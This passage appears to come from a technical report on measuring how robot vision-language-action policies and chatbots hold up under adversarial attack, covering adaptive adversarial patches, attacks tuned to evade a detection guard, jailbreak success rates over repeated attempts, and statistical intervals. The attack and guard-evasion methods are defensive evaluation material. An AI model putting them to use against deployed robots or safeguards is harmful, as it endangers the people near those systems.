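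*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. It cites a 2025 result that models trained on limited sets of attacks can remain vulnerable to adaptive ones.

#### A defended policy that acts over many steps

The board game Go is a closer comparison to robot control than image classification is, because a robot policy makes hundreds of decisions in a row and an image classifier makes only one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. An earlier team had trained an adversary, a second program built solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise.

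KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The defended version never lost to the original adversary, so the residual rate under the fixed attack was 0%. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended version, which raised the adversary's win rate to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used to train the defended version, and the new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

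The researchers also tried nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, the defender trained against the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had practised on. But a new adversary, trained from a different starting point with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender, beat it in 81% of games.

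This training offered some protection. The adversary won 81% of games when the defender explored 512 possible continuations before each move, but only 4% when it explored 4,096. Another adversary, the last from the nine rounds, still won 42% of games when the defender explored 65,536.

The Go result shows that even a policy with superhuman skill can beat a fixed attack every time and still lose nearly every game to a rebuilt one. It doesn't predict how far a robot's residual rate would rise, because the two settings differ. A Go adversary responds to every move, whereas a patch taped to a table stays the same throughout a run. The adversary could also play enormous numbers of practice games, which would be impractical on a real arm, though an attacker might practise in a simulator.

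### Robot defences tested with rebuilt attacks

Few robot studies have tested a defence this way. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It applied Xu and colleagues' encoder retraining to OpenVLA-OFT, which has one fixed camera and one wrist camera, and then regenerated the EDPA patches. Xu and colleagues did not report regenerating the patches after retraining.

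The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a defence learned on some tasks could protect a policy trained for others. For the Spatial and Object suites, they subtracted the original encoder's parameters from the retrained encoder's to isolate the change the defence made. They then averaged the two changes. Because the changes pointed in quite different directions, averaging shrank them, so they scaled the average back up by about 35% before adding it to the encoders for Goal and Long.

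They then attacked both cameras at once. They optimised the fixed patches against the undefended policy. For the adaptive test, they optimised new patches against each defended policy, using the same number of steps. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot failed its task, with 500 runs for each figure.

| Suite | Defence | No patch | Fixed patches | Rebuilt patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
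| Goal | None | 2.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Goal | Retrained on Goal | 3.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Goal | Transferred from other suites | 2.8% | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Long | None | 6.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Long | Retrained on Long | 7.4% | 14.8% | 56.2% |
| Long | Transferred from other suites | 7.6% | 20.6% | 53.4% |

After retraining on Goal, the robot fails about as rarely with the fixed patches as it does with no patch. Rebuilding the patches against the retrained policy almost quadruples the failure rate on both suites, to more than half of runs on Long.

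The defence still helped considerably against rebuilt patches. On Goal, it cut the failure rate from 77.8% to 14.6%, so it held up much better than the defence in the infrared experiment. Even on Long, it prevented more than a third of the failures.

The fixed and rebuilt attacks also rank the defences differently. On Long, retraining on the suite itself beats the transferred defence by 5.8 percentage points with fixed patches but trails it by 2.8 points with rebuilt ones. The second difference could be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that the two defences perform about equally well against this adaptive attack.

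A stronger attack might do more damage than these figures suggest. The researchers optimised a patch for each camera separately and then combined the patches, so they did not search for a pair that works well together. EDPA is also designed to corrupt the policy's representation of the image, which is only an indirect way to make the robot fail.

#### An attacker who knows about the guard

Wang and colleagues tested their guard, which checks the policy's visual features against the joint sensors, on an attacker who knows how it works. An ordinary UADA patch tries to maximise the error in the robot's actions. The adaptive version instead maximises

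action error − λ × discrepancy,

where the discrepancy is the guard's own alarm score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection.

When λ was small, the patch still disrupted the robot but the guard detected it. Raising λ made the patch hard to detect, but it then did little more damage than random noise. A second adaptive attack, which was designed to preserve the visual features of the robot itself, also became weaker as it preserved more of them. No tested setting made either attack both effective and hard to detect.

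This is an encouraging result for a guard that checks something the attack has to disturb. But both attacks are variants of UADA, tested on OpenVLA in a single LIBERO suite. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could disrupt how the policy perceives an object while leaving its perception of the robot intact. An attacker who knew about the guard would probably try that first, but neither adaptive attack does.

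#### What remains untested

*RECLAIM*, which finds and masks patches, reports results only for patches generated in advance. It would also be harder to attack adaptively. At regular intervals, it tries up to nine ways of editing each suspicious region, discards those that miss certain thresholds and picks the best of the rest. Small changes to a patch may have no effect on that choice until they suddenly change it, so a gradient-based attack could fail even if the defence is not robust. A trial-and-error search, like the one in the infrared study, would be a fairer test.

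The adaptive results for robots also cover only task failure in simulation. Rebuilding an attack to cause harm might raise the rate of unsafe events more than it raises the failure rate, because existing patches are not designed to cause harm.

### Choosing the worst attack for each scenario

An attacker can also switch to a different kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested retrained versions of the original OpenVLA on Goal against EDPA and against AGSD, a patch attack that draws the model's attention away from the task. The policy retrained on EDPA patches failed in 39.6% of runs under EDPA and 97.2% under AGSD. A policy retrained with SARF, which counters this diversion of attention, failed in 25.4% of runs under EDPA and 27.0% under AGSD. SARF comes from the same paper as AGSD, so part of its success may be due to its being designed against AGSD.

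The attack that works best on an undefended policy may not be the one that works best once the policy is defended. Of the four attacks in *RECLAIM*, UPA was the least effective without the defence, causing a failure rate of 91% compared with 97% to 100% for the others. With the defence on, it was the most effective, at 62% compared with 45% to 47%.

Testers who use several attacks usually report each attack's average success rate. These averages can understate how often an attacker could succeed by choosing the attack to suit each scenario. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. Attack A always works in scenarios 1 to 3, attack B always works in scenarios 4 to 6, and each fails in all the others. Both have an ASR of 30%, but an attacker who uses A in the first three scenarios and B in the next three succeeds in 60% of the test.

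Let r(s, A) be the success rate of attack A in scenario s, and let S be the number of scenarios. The worst-case rate takes the highest success rate in each scenario first and then averages:

worst-case ASR = (1/S) Σₛ maxₐ r(s, A).

Averaging each attack's success over the scenarios and then picking the highest average gives 30% in the example. The two methods agree only if one attack is at least as good as the others in every scenario. For instance, if A and B both worked only in scenarios 1 to 3, the worst-case rate would also be 30%.

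Published averages do not show how often different attacks succeed in the same scenarios. If two attacks each have an ASR of 30%, the worst-case rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Calculating it requires the results for each scenario, so testers should publish those as well as the averages.

#### When the worst case is the wrong measure

The worst-case rate assumes that the attacker knows the scenario before choosing the attack, as when somebody hears the instruction and then places an object on the table. An attacker who tapes one patch to a kitchen wall for a month can't tailor it to each scenario, because the robot will carry out many different tasks in front of it. For that attacker, the right figure is the rate of the best single attack, which is 30% in the example.

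Chance can also inflate the worst-case rate. Suppose four attacks each have a 10% chance of success in every scenario, and testers run each attack once per scenario. Taking the highest observed result in each scenario would give a worst-case rate of about 34%, because that is how often at least one of the four attacks would succeed (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344). Yet no attack has a true success rate above 10%. Testers can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the attack for each scenario and a fresh set to measure its success rate.

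### Signs that an adaptive test was too weak

A low residual rate in an adaptive test can mean that the policy is robust or that the testers searched badly. Several results suggest a bad search:

- **The rebuilt attack does no better than the fixed one.** The attacker could have reused the fixed attack, so if the rebuilt one does clearly worse, the search missed an attack the testers already had. If the two do equally well, the defence may be robust, but the testers should try another search before concluding that.
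- **An attack built for another policy works better.** In the Go experiment, three of the nine defenders lost relatively few games to the adversaries trained specifically to beat them. The final adversary, trained against a later defender, then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those defenders were not especially robust and that their own adversaries had got stuck during training.
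- **A cruder method works better.** Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning when random search finds attacks that a gradient-based method misses, because the defence may simply be blocking the gradient.
- **Relaxing the limits makes no difference.** A patch that covers the whole image should make almost any policy fail its task. If it doesn't, the attack code probably contains an error. This check is less useful for physical harm, because a robot that stops when it can't see may be behaving correctly.
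- **The attack leaves out part of the defence.** If a policy has a guard, the testers should optimise the attack against the policy and the guard together. A patch optimised against the policy alone is still a fixed attack as far as the guard is concerned.

Where the search begins also matters. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned to exploit rings of stones. The new adversary found an entirely different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a defended version of KataGo that explored 512 continuations per move. Starting every search from the known attack would probably have produced more variations on the ring.

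## How attack effort and repeated attempts change the rate

How often an attack works depends on how much the attacker can do. A policy that almost never acts unsafely when an attacker can change only a single pixel may well do so when the attacker can spend a week on the attack and try it a thousand times. The attack budget is the set of limits on the size of the change, the attacker's access to the policy, and the number of optimisation steps, queries to the policy and attempts. A residual attack success rate (ASR) is undefined until the testers state all of these limits.

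### The parts of a budget

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended OpenVLA with faint changes to its camera images. Each colour value of a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and a limit of 4/255 means no value may change by more than 4. The attack starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step to move the policy's internal representation of the image away from the original. The table gives the share of failed tasks, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

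| Largest change to a pixel | Optimisation steps | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.5% |
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 90.7% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100% |

Random noise of up to 4/255 raised the failure rate only to about 25%, so size alone does very little. The number of steps matters a great deal. With the limit held at 4/255, two extra steps raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 100%, so someone reporting only the limit could correctly give either figure. The researchers also increased the steps along with the limit, so comparing the rows for 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

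Computing time is harder to compare because the older UADA patch is computed only once, while *ADVLA* computes a new change for every camera image. The patch took about 15 hours to compute for one suite, but an attacker can then print it. Each ADVLA step takes about 0.06 seconds, but the attacker has to control the camera feed throughout the run. Six steps take 0.36 seconds, and a robot that receives 20 commands a second has only 0.05 seconds between them. Unlike a simulator, a real arm can't pause while the change is computed.

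Studies also measure attack effort in different units. *Hidden in Plain Sight* allows 100 updates to each patch but 100 × K queries, so an update can take many queries. *SABER*, which rewrites instructions, counts tool calls and edited characters. These units can't be converted into one another, so testers should report each one separately.

An attacker's access can also vary by degree. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* tests four settings that differ in how much of a run the attacker can observe.

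Some of an attack's effort may come before the official search begins. *DMT-Attack* looks for disruptive tablecloth textures. In one test, three rounds of search produced a texture that made 33.3% of otherwise successful runs fail, but that search built on an earlier one that used 200 rollouts. Without the earlier search, three rounds achieved 0%, so counting only the three rounds would badly underestimate the effort involved. After 24 rounds the gap was much smaller, at 37.0% with the earlier search and 29.6% without it.

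### What ten steps of search measure

In *RedVLA*, Zhang and colleagues ran a ten-step search that moves the hazardous object between runs. They plotted the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of steps for π0 and for VLA-Adapter-Pro, a lightweight VLA. Both curves rose steadily, with the largest gains in the first six steps. The ASR for VLA-Adapter-Pro started higher and levelled off sooner, while the ASR for π0 kept rising for longer on harms that involve repeated events or two events in order. Stopping after two steps would therefore have made π0 look safer than it did after ten.

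Part of this rise probably comes from repetition rather than better placement. The search stops at the first unsafe event, so each extra step also gives the policy another chance to act unsafely. Against π0.5, the search succeeded in 95.5% of cases, but when the researchers replayed the finished scenes, a single run was unsafe 59.3% of the time, barely more than the 57.0% for the scenes before any search.

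Better placement did help against some other policies. Averaged over the policies, the search raised the one-run rate by 10.3 percentage points. The 95.5% is how often an attacker finds an unsafe run within ten steps, whereas the 59.3% is how often the resulting scene produces unsafe behaviour on the next run.

### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose an attack has probability p of success in one scenario, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

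ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Even a low residual rate gives an attacker a high chance of success over many attempts. If p is 2% in a scenario and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50, and 87% in 100.

For a whole test, ASR@k is the average of this quantity over the scenarios, and it can't be calculated from the average p alone. If p is 10% in every scenario, ASR@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the attack always works in a tenth of the scenarios and never works in the rest, the average p is still 10%, but ASR@10 is only 10%, because further attempts don't change the outcome in any scenario.

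Most real tests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats p as varying between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and the average p is a / (a + b). The share of scenarios in which all k attempts fail is then

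b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

The table applies this to two distributions with an average of 10% and adds the two extremes.

| How p varies between scenarios | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every scenario | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Moderately (a = 1, b = 9) | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Strongly (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| 100% in a tenth, 0% in the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

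A test with one attempt per scenario cannot distinguish these four policies, so it could also miss the harm a defence does. A defence that made the worst scenarios safer but all the others slightly dangerous might leave the one-attempt rate unchanged while raising the ten-attempt rate from 10% to 65%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in a chatbot when they raised its temperature, which makes responses more random. The average chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% over most of the temperature range, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses was harmful rose. This happened because more requests went from having almost no chance of producing a harmful response to having a small one.

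### Estimating ASR@k from a set of trials

Testers don't know p, but they can run each scenario n times and count the successes, c. They could then ask how often a random selection of k of those n runs would include at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible selections contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%.

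*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the counting estimator because putting the measured rate, c/n, into the earlier formula gives a biased estimate. With c/n = 20%, that formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The shortcut underestimates ASR@k on average, as a small example shows. If p is 50% and n = k = 2, the true ASR@2 is 75%. Two trials give no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The counting estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%, the true value.

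The estimator works only up to k = n, so ten trials are too few to estimate ASR@50. It also gives zero for every k if no trial succeeds. A scenario with p = 2% would produce no successes in ten trials 82% of the time, so each estimate needs a confidence interval.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, also reports the expected number of attempts needed to reach the first success if the recorded runs are put in random order. For n runs with c successes, this is (n + 1)/(c + 1), or about 3.7 attempts in the example with ten runs and two successes. This number may be easier to picture than a probability. The study takes its median over only the requests where the attack worked at least once, so readers also need to know the share of requests where it never worked.

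According to the same study, repeated attempts count only if they differ. A simulated robot that starts from an identical state and always chooses its most probable action will repeat the same run, so a hundred attempts give no more information than one. Testers can vary the starting state, the policy's random choices or the attack itself, but they should vary only what would vary for a real attacker.

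Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to flag a safe run by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe runs, a perfectly safe policy would appear to have an ASR@10 of 40%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent a chatbot 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A crude judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for every request, while a stricter AI judge found at least one for half of them. Rechecking flagged runs by hand therefore matters even more for ASR@k than for a one-attempt rate.

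### Rankings that change with k

*RedVLA* provides the clearest robot data on repeated attempts. After the search, Zhang and colleagues ran each policy on scenes optimised against it and on scenes optimised against the other policies. The table covers the first set. Its last column shows what ASR@5 would be if p were the same in every scenario.

| Policy | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@5 if p never varied |
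|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 45.9% | 63.7% | 95.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.5% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 64.3% | 81.7% | 99.4% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 69.5% | 80.5% | 99.7% |
| π0 | 57.8% | 89.3% | 98.7% |
| π0.5 | 59.3% | 87.7% | 98.9% |

The gap between OpenVLA and π0 grows from 11.9 points with one attempt to 25.6 points with five. π0 also moves from second least vulnerable of the six policies with one attempt to most vulnerable with five, replacing OpenVLA-OFT.

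The last column suggests why. OpenVLA's measured ASR@5 is far below 95.4%, so its risk must be concentrated in certain scenes, where it behaves unsafely nearly every time, while in others it almost never does. π0's risk is spread more evenly, so a scene it handles safely once may well go wrong on a later run. None of these policies had a defence, but the same reversal could easily occur between two defended policies.

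Access to the target policy made attacks on OpenVLA more successful but made almost no difference for π0. Scenes optimised against π0 had an ASR@5 of 53.3% on OpenVLA, about 10 points lower than scenes optimised against OpenVLA itself. Scenes optimised against OpenVLA reached 88.6% on π0, compared with 89.3% for scenes optimised against π0 itself.

### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Published comparisons sometimes use different values of k for different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of the chatbot Llama 2 in which a method called Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and an older method, GCG, had 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and kept the one that looked most harmful. GCG optimised a string of text for 500 steps and then got a single response.

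The 89% therefore measures roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 31% measures how often a single response is. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. GCG's 500 steps had produced a series of candidate strings, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them and counted a success if any worked. Generation Exploitation might still have had the higher success rate, but we can't tell from the published figures.

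An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with a repeated-sampling baseline, in which the unmodified request gets the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The 5-point gap is not reliable because the two studies used different judges, but much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness could have come from the number of attempts.

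Changing the number of attempts can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the chatbot Vicuna. A rewording attack with up to 25 responses succeeded 64% of the time, while a fictional-story attack with one response succeeded 32% of the time. When each attack had at most five responses, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. The rewording attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

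For a robot, the right baseline depends on what the attack adds. To measure the effect of the search in *RedVLA*, testers should run the unoptimised scene k times, with the knife or bottle already in it. π0's ASR@5 was 82.6% in those scenes and 89.3% after the search. Most of the 89.3% therefore came from putting a hazard in the robot's way and letting it try five times. Comparing against an ordinary scene with no added hazard measures the effect of the whole attack.

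### Which k suits a robot

A chatbot attacker can send thousands of requests from a laptop, so a large number of attempts, k, is often realistic. An attacker who has to enter a kitchen and lay a knife on a cup may get only one or two. Practice runs in a simulator take little effort, but they should count toward the search budget, and k should include only attempts on the robot that could cause harm.

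Which measure to use depends on whether the harm is reversible. If the robot could scald somebody, one success is already serious, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the robot would only knock over empty plastic cups, the expected number of incidents is more informative. This is k × p, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. In ten attempts with a 10% chance each, the robot knocks over one cup on average.

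**Whether anybody notices a failed attempt.** Suppose somebody notices each failed attempt with probability d and removes the attack. If the attempts would otherwise continue indefinitely, the probability of eventual success is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)].

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attack has a 17% chance of succeeding before anyone notices a failed attempt when people notice one failure in ten, and a 4% chance when they notice half. An inconspicuous attack therefore gets more attempts. In simulation, an automatic image detector flagged 45% of the scenes with *DMT-Attack*'s natural-looking textures, compared with at least 97.5% of those with conventional patches. A conspicuous patch with a higher success rate per attempt could be less dangerous over a month because somebody would remove it on the first day.

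A robot may see a patch taped to a kitchen wall 200 times a day. If all those runs repeat one scenario in which the attack has a 2% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success on the first day is 98%. If the attack has no chance of working in that scenario, repeating it doesn't raise the risk.

The calculation changes if each run uses a newly drawn scenario. The average p is then enough to calculate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because every run has the same overall chance of success. With an average of 10%, ten new scenarios give a 65% chance of at least one success, even if the attack always works in a tenth of scenarios and never works in the rest. Testers should therefore report whether their k attempts repeat one scenario or use different ones.

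### Plotting success against effort

No single budget suits every attacker, so testers should report the rate as a curve. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of repeated requests. For a robot, at least two curves are useful, one for the number of attempts and one for the amount of search before the first attempt. Each should hold the rest of the budget fixed. If the size limit and the step count rise together, as in the ADVLA table, readers can't tell which one changed the rate.

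The attempts curve should run from k = 1 to the largest k the threat model allows, with the repeated-sampling baseline on the same axes. The search curve should start at zero steps and count any earlier search the attack builds on. If the curves for two defences cross, the better defence depends on how persistent the attacker is, and a rate reported at only one budget would hide that.

A curve that levels off describes only one search method, so a stronger attacker might still succeed. In the tablecloth experiments, two other search methods reached 31.7% and 33.8% after 30 rounds. *DMT-Attack*, which had a head start, reached 51.2% after three rounds and only 57.9% after 30.

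## Trials, seeds and statistical uncertainty

Each point on such a curve comes from a limited number of runs, so it would come out differently if the testers repeated the experiment. Its uncertainty depends on the number of runs and on how many trained policies, attack versions and starting scenes they covered.

### Intervals for a single rate

The simplest model treats each attacked run as an independent event with the same probability p of failure. The number of failures X in n runs then follows the binomial distribution:

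P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

In the duck-and-bowl test, Wang and colleagues ran the guarded robot 20 times with an adversarial patch in view, and it failed four times. The measured residual failure rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be lower or higher. A true rate of 10% would produce exactly four failures 9% of the time, and a true rate of 35% would do so 7% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

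The true residual failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.7% to 43.7%. These are the limits of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial formula. If the true rate were 5.7%, four or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 43.7%, four or fewer would be equally rare.

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation instead. It contains every p for which the measured rate p̂ is within z = 1.96 standard errors of p, and its limits are

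[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 4 failures in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true failure rate is 8% to 42%. Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider, but they contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever it is, which makes them the more cautious choice for a safety claim.

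The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly with small samples and low rates. If no run fails, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, recommends Wilson intervals for this reason. In the worst case, when the true rate is near 50%, a Wilson interval needs 21 runs for a margin of ±20 percentage points, 93 for ±10 and 381 for ±5.

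### The joint-sensor guard in detail

With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the real-robot results are:

| Condition | Failed runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no guard | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Patch, no guard | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| Patch, guard | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |

The guard clearly helped, because a gap as large as the one between 75% and 20% would appear in about one in 800 experiments if the guard had no effect. It is much less clear whether the guard brought the robot back to normal, because a gap like the one between 20% and 5% would appear by chance about a third of the time.

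The simulated tests are much larger. The guard uses the joint readings to work out which regions of the camera image should contain the wrist and gripper. It then scores how closely the policy's visual features in each region resemble the robot rather than the background, having learned both from 1,000 clean frames per suite. The alarm score is

D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²),

where wₖ is region k's share of the total resemblance to the robot, and dₖ is its distance from the nearest region where the robot should be. Robot-like features in the wrong place therefore raise D. When D passes a threshold, the guard stops the visual encoder from attending to the most suspicious regions, one after another, until D falls below the threshold or the guard reaches its masking limit.

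Wang and colleagues set the guard's threshold to allow false alarms on at most 5% of images with a harmless noise patch, without using any attacks. The guard caught 97.8% of attacked frames with OpenVLA and 93.8% with π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames, respectively.

The next table gives failure rates in full simulated runs, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 runs per suite. VLA-Hijack is designed to hide the robot from the policy, and the phantom attack adds a second robot arm to the scene. The other six attacks are adversarial patches, four of which work only on policies that choose actions from bins, as OpenVLA does.

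| Attack | OpenVLA, no guard | OpenVLA, guard | π0, no guard | π0, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| VLA-Hijack | 98.0% | 37.8% | 78.8% | 10.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 100% | 37.0% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| EDPA | 99.8% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 7.8% |
| UMA | 99.8% | 39.5% | – | – |
| UADA | 100% | 35.8% | – | – |
| UPA | 95.3% | 38.5% | – | – |
| TMA | 100% | 35.5% | – | – |
| Phantom arm | 96.0% | 39.8% | 54.8% | 17.0% |

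The guard removed most of the damage from every attack on OpenVLA and did not lower the average success rate when there was no attack. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but each OpenVLA figure comes from 400 runs, so its margin of error is about 5 points. The guarded rates under the eight attacks differ by at most 4.3 points, so the data do not show which attack is the most dangerous. The phantom arm's effect on guarded π0 is less likely to be due to chance, since it doubled the failure rate from 8.3% to 17.0%.

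The guarded π0's low failure rates under EDPA and UPA-RFAS are weaker evidence that the guard works, because these attacks did little damage without it. The researchers optimised every patch on the Spatial suite only, and the EDPA and UPA-RFAS patches transferred poorly to π0 on some other suites.

The paper also describes the simulated attacks as ones the guard had detected. If the tests left out undetected attacks, the true residual rates are higher. On Long, the guard missed 8% of attacked frames with OpenVLA. If it missed the same share of whole runs, the average failure rate there would rise from 54.5% to about 58%.

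The guard outperforms image-only detectors mainly on attacks that look natural. With OpenVLA, it ranked a random phantom-arm frame as more suspicious than a random clean one 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the best of five image-only methods. Changes in lighting and background reduced its accuracy only slightly. But it reacted to a camera rotated by only 3 degrees, so a knock to the camera could set off false alarms until an engineer recalibrated it.

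### When no attack succeeds

A defended policy that survives every attack in a test can still have a residual rate above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which n runs in a row would be safe only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Runs with no unsafe event | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
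| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The guard detected the patch in all 20 attacked runs on the real robot, but this result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

A short series of trials without a collision is weak evidence that a policy is safe. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recorded no collisions in 18 runs of one pancake-flipping policy and two in 17 runs of another. If the first policy had the second's measured collision rate of 12%, it would still complete 18 runs without a collision about 10% of the time.

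One unsafe event in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, so a test large enough to support a strong claim can still support a fairly strong one after a single unsafe run. The bound also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 90% of unsafe events, 100 runs with none flagged give an upper bound of 3.3% instead of 3.0%.

### What a single trained policy leaves out

The intervals so far cover only the chance variation between runs of one policy under one attack. Results can vary for four reasons:

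- **Training seed.** This sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the demonstrations. Retraining with another seed produces a different policy.
- **Attack seed.** This sets where the search for an attack begins. Another seed usually produces a different patch, which may work better or worse.
- **Starting state.** The arm and objects begin each run in particular positions.
- **Rollout seed.** This sets the randomness during a run, such as the noise that π0 turns into a command. On a real arm, small differences in friction and timing have a similar effect, and testers can't reset them.

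Running one trained policy many times does not show how a retrained version would behave. Suppose a developer trains a defended policy three times, and the three versions have true residual rates of 2%, 5% and 17%. Testing the first version 10,000 times would give a rate of about 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That margin is correct for the first version, but it does not include the variation between versions, one of which is about eight times as vulnerable as the first.

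Someone who plans to deploy the first version needs to know only that version's rate. A claim that a training method makes policies safer covers all three versions, and also versions nobody has trained yet. Similarly, a test with one patch measures only the danger from that patch.

#### What a published "±" covers

Depending on the paper, the number after the "±" sign can be the standard deviation across seeds, the standard error of the mean, or half the width of a confidence interval. These can differ severalfold for the same data.

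*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (Liang, Peng et al., 2026) reports two kinds of uncertainty for π0.5 trained with an added memory. Its success rate on LIBERO's Long suite was 96.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between three training seeds. The 95% interval, 95.9% to 97.7%, reflects the limited number of runs (1,500 in total). Neither figure measures how well the policy would do on tasks outside the suite.

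Retraining made little difference in that case, but it mattered a great deal for a version of the policy with a simplified memory. That version succeeded in 13.3% ± 8.3 of runs on a simulated task that required the robot to wait before passing through an opening. Each seed had about 200 runs, so chance variation between runs would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. Most of the spread must therefore come from differences between the trained policies.

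Three seeds are too few to measure this spread well. If results across seeds are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 1 point is consistent with a true value between 0.5 and 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of three seeds extends about 2.5 measured standard deviations either side of it, which gives 13.3% ± 21 points for the memory example. Abuelsamen therefore suggests reporting the range across three seeds and stating that it is not a confidence interval.

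### Repeated runs of the same task

Two runs of the same task are more likely to have the same outcome than two runs of different tasks. Statisticians call such groups of related runs clusters. If each cluster has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

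design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. A typical LIBERO test has ten tasks with 50 runs each. If the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 500 runs are equivalent to about 85 independent ones. For a measured rate of 10%, the margin of error is then about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all 500 runs were independent.

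Adding runs to the same ten tasks helps less and less. Five runs per task are equivalent to about 36 independent runs, and 50 per task to about 85. The effective number can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 100 here. Running 500 different tasks once each would give the full 500 independent runs.

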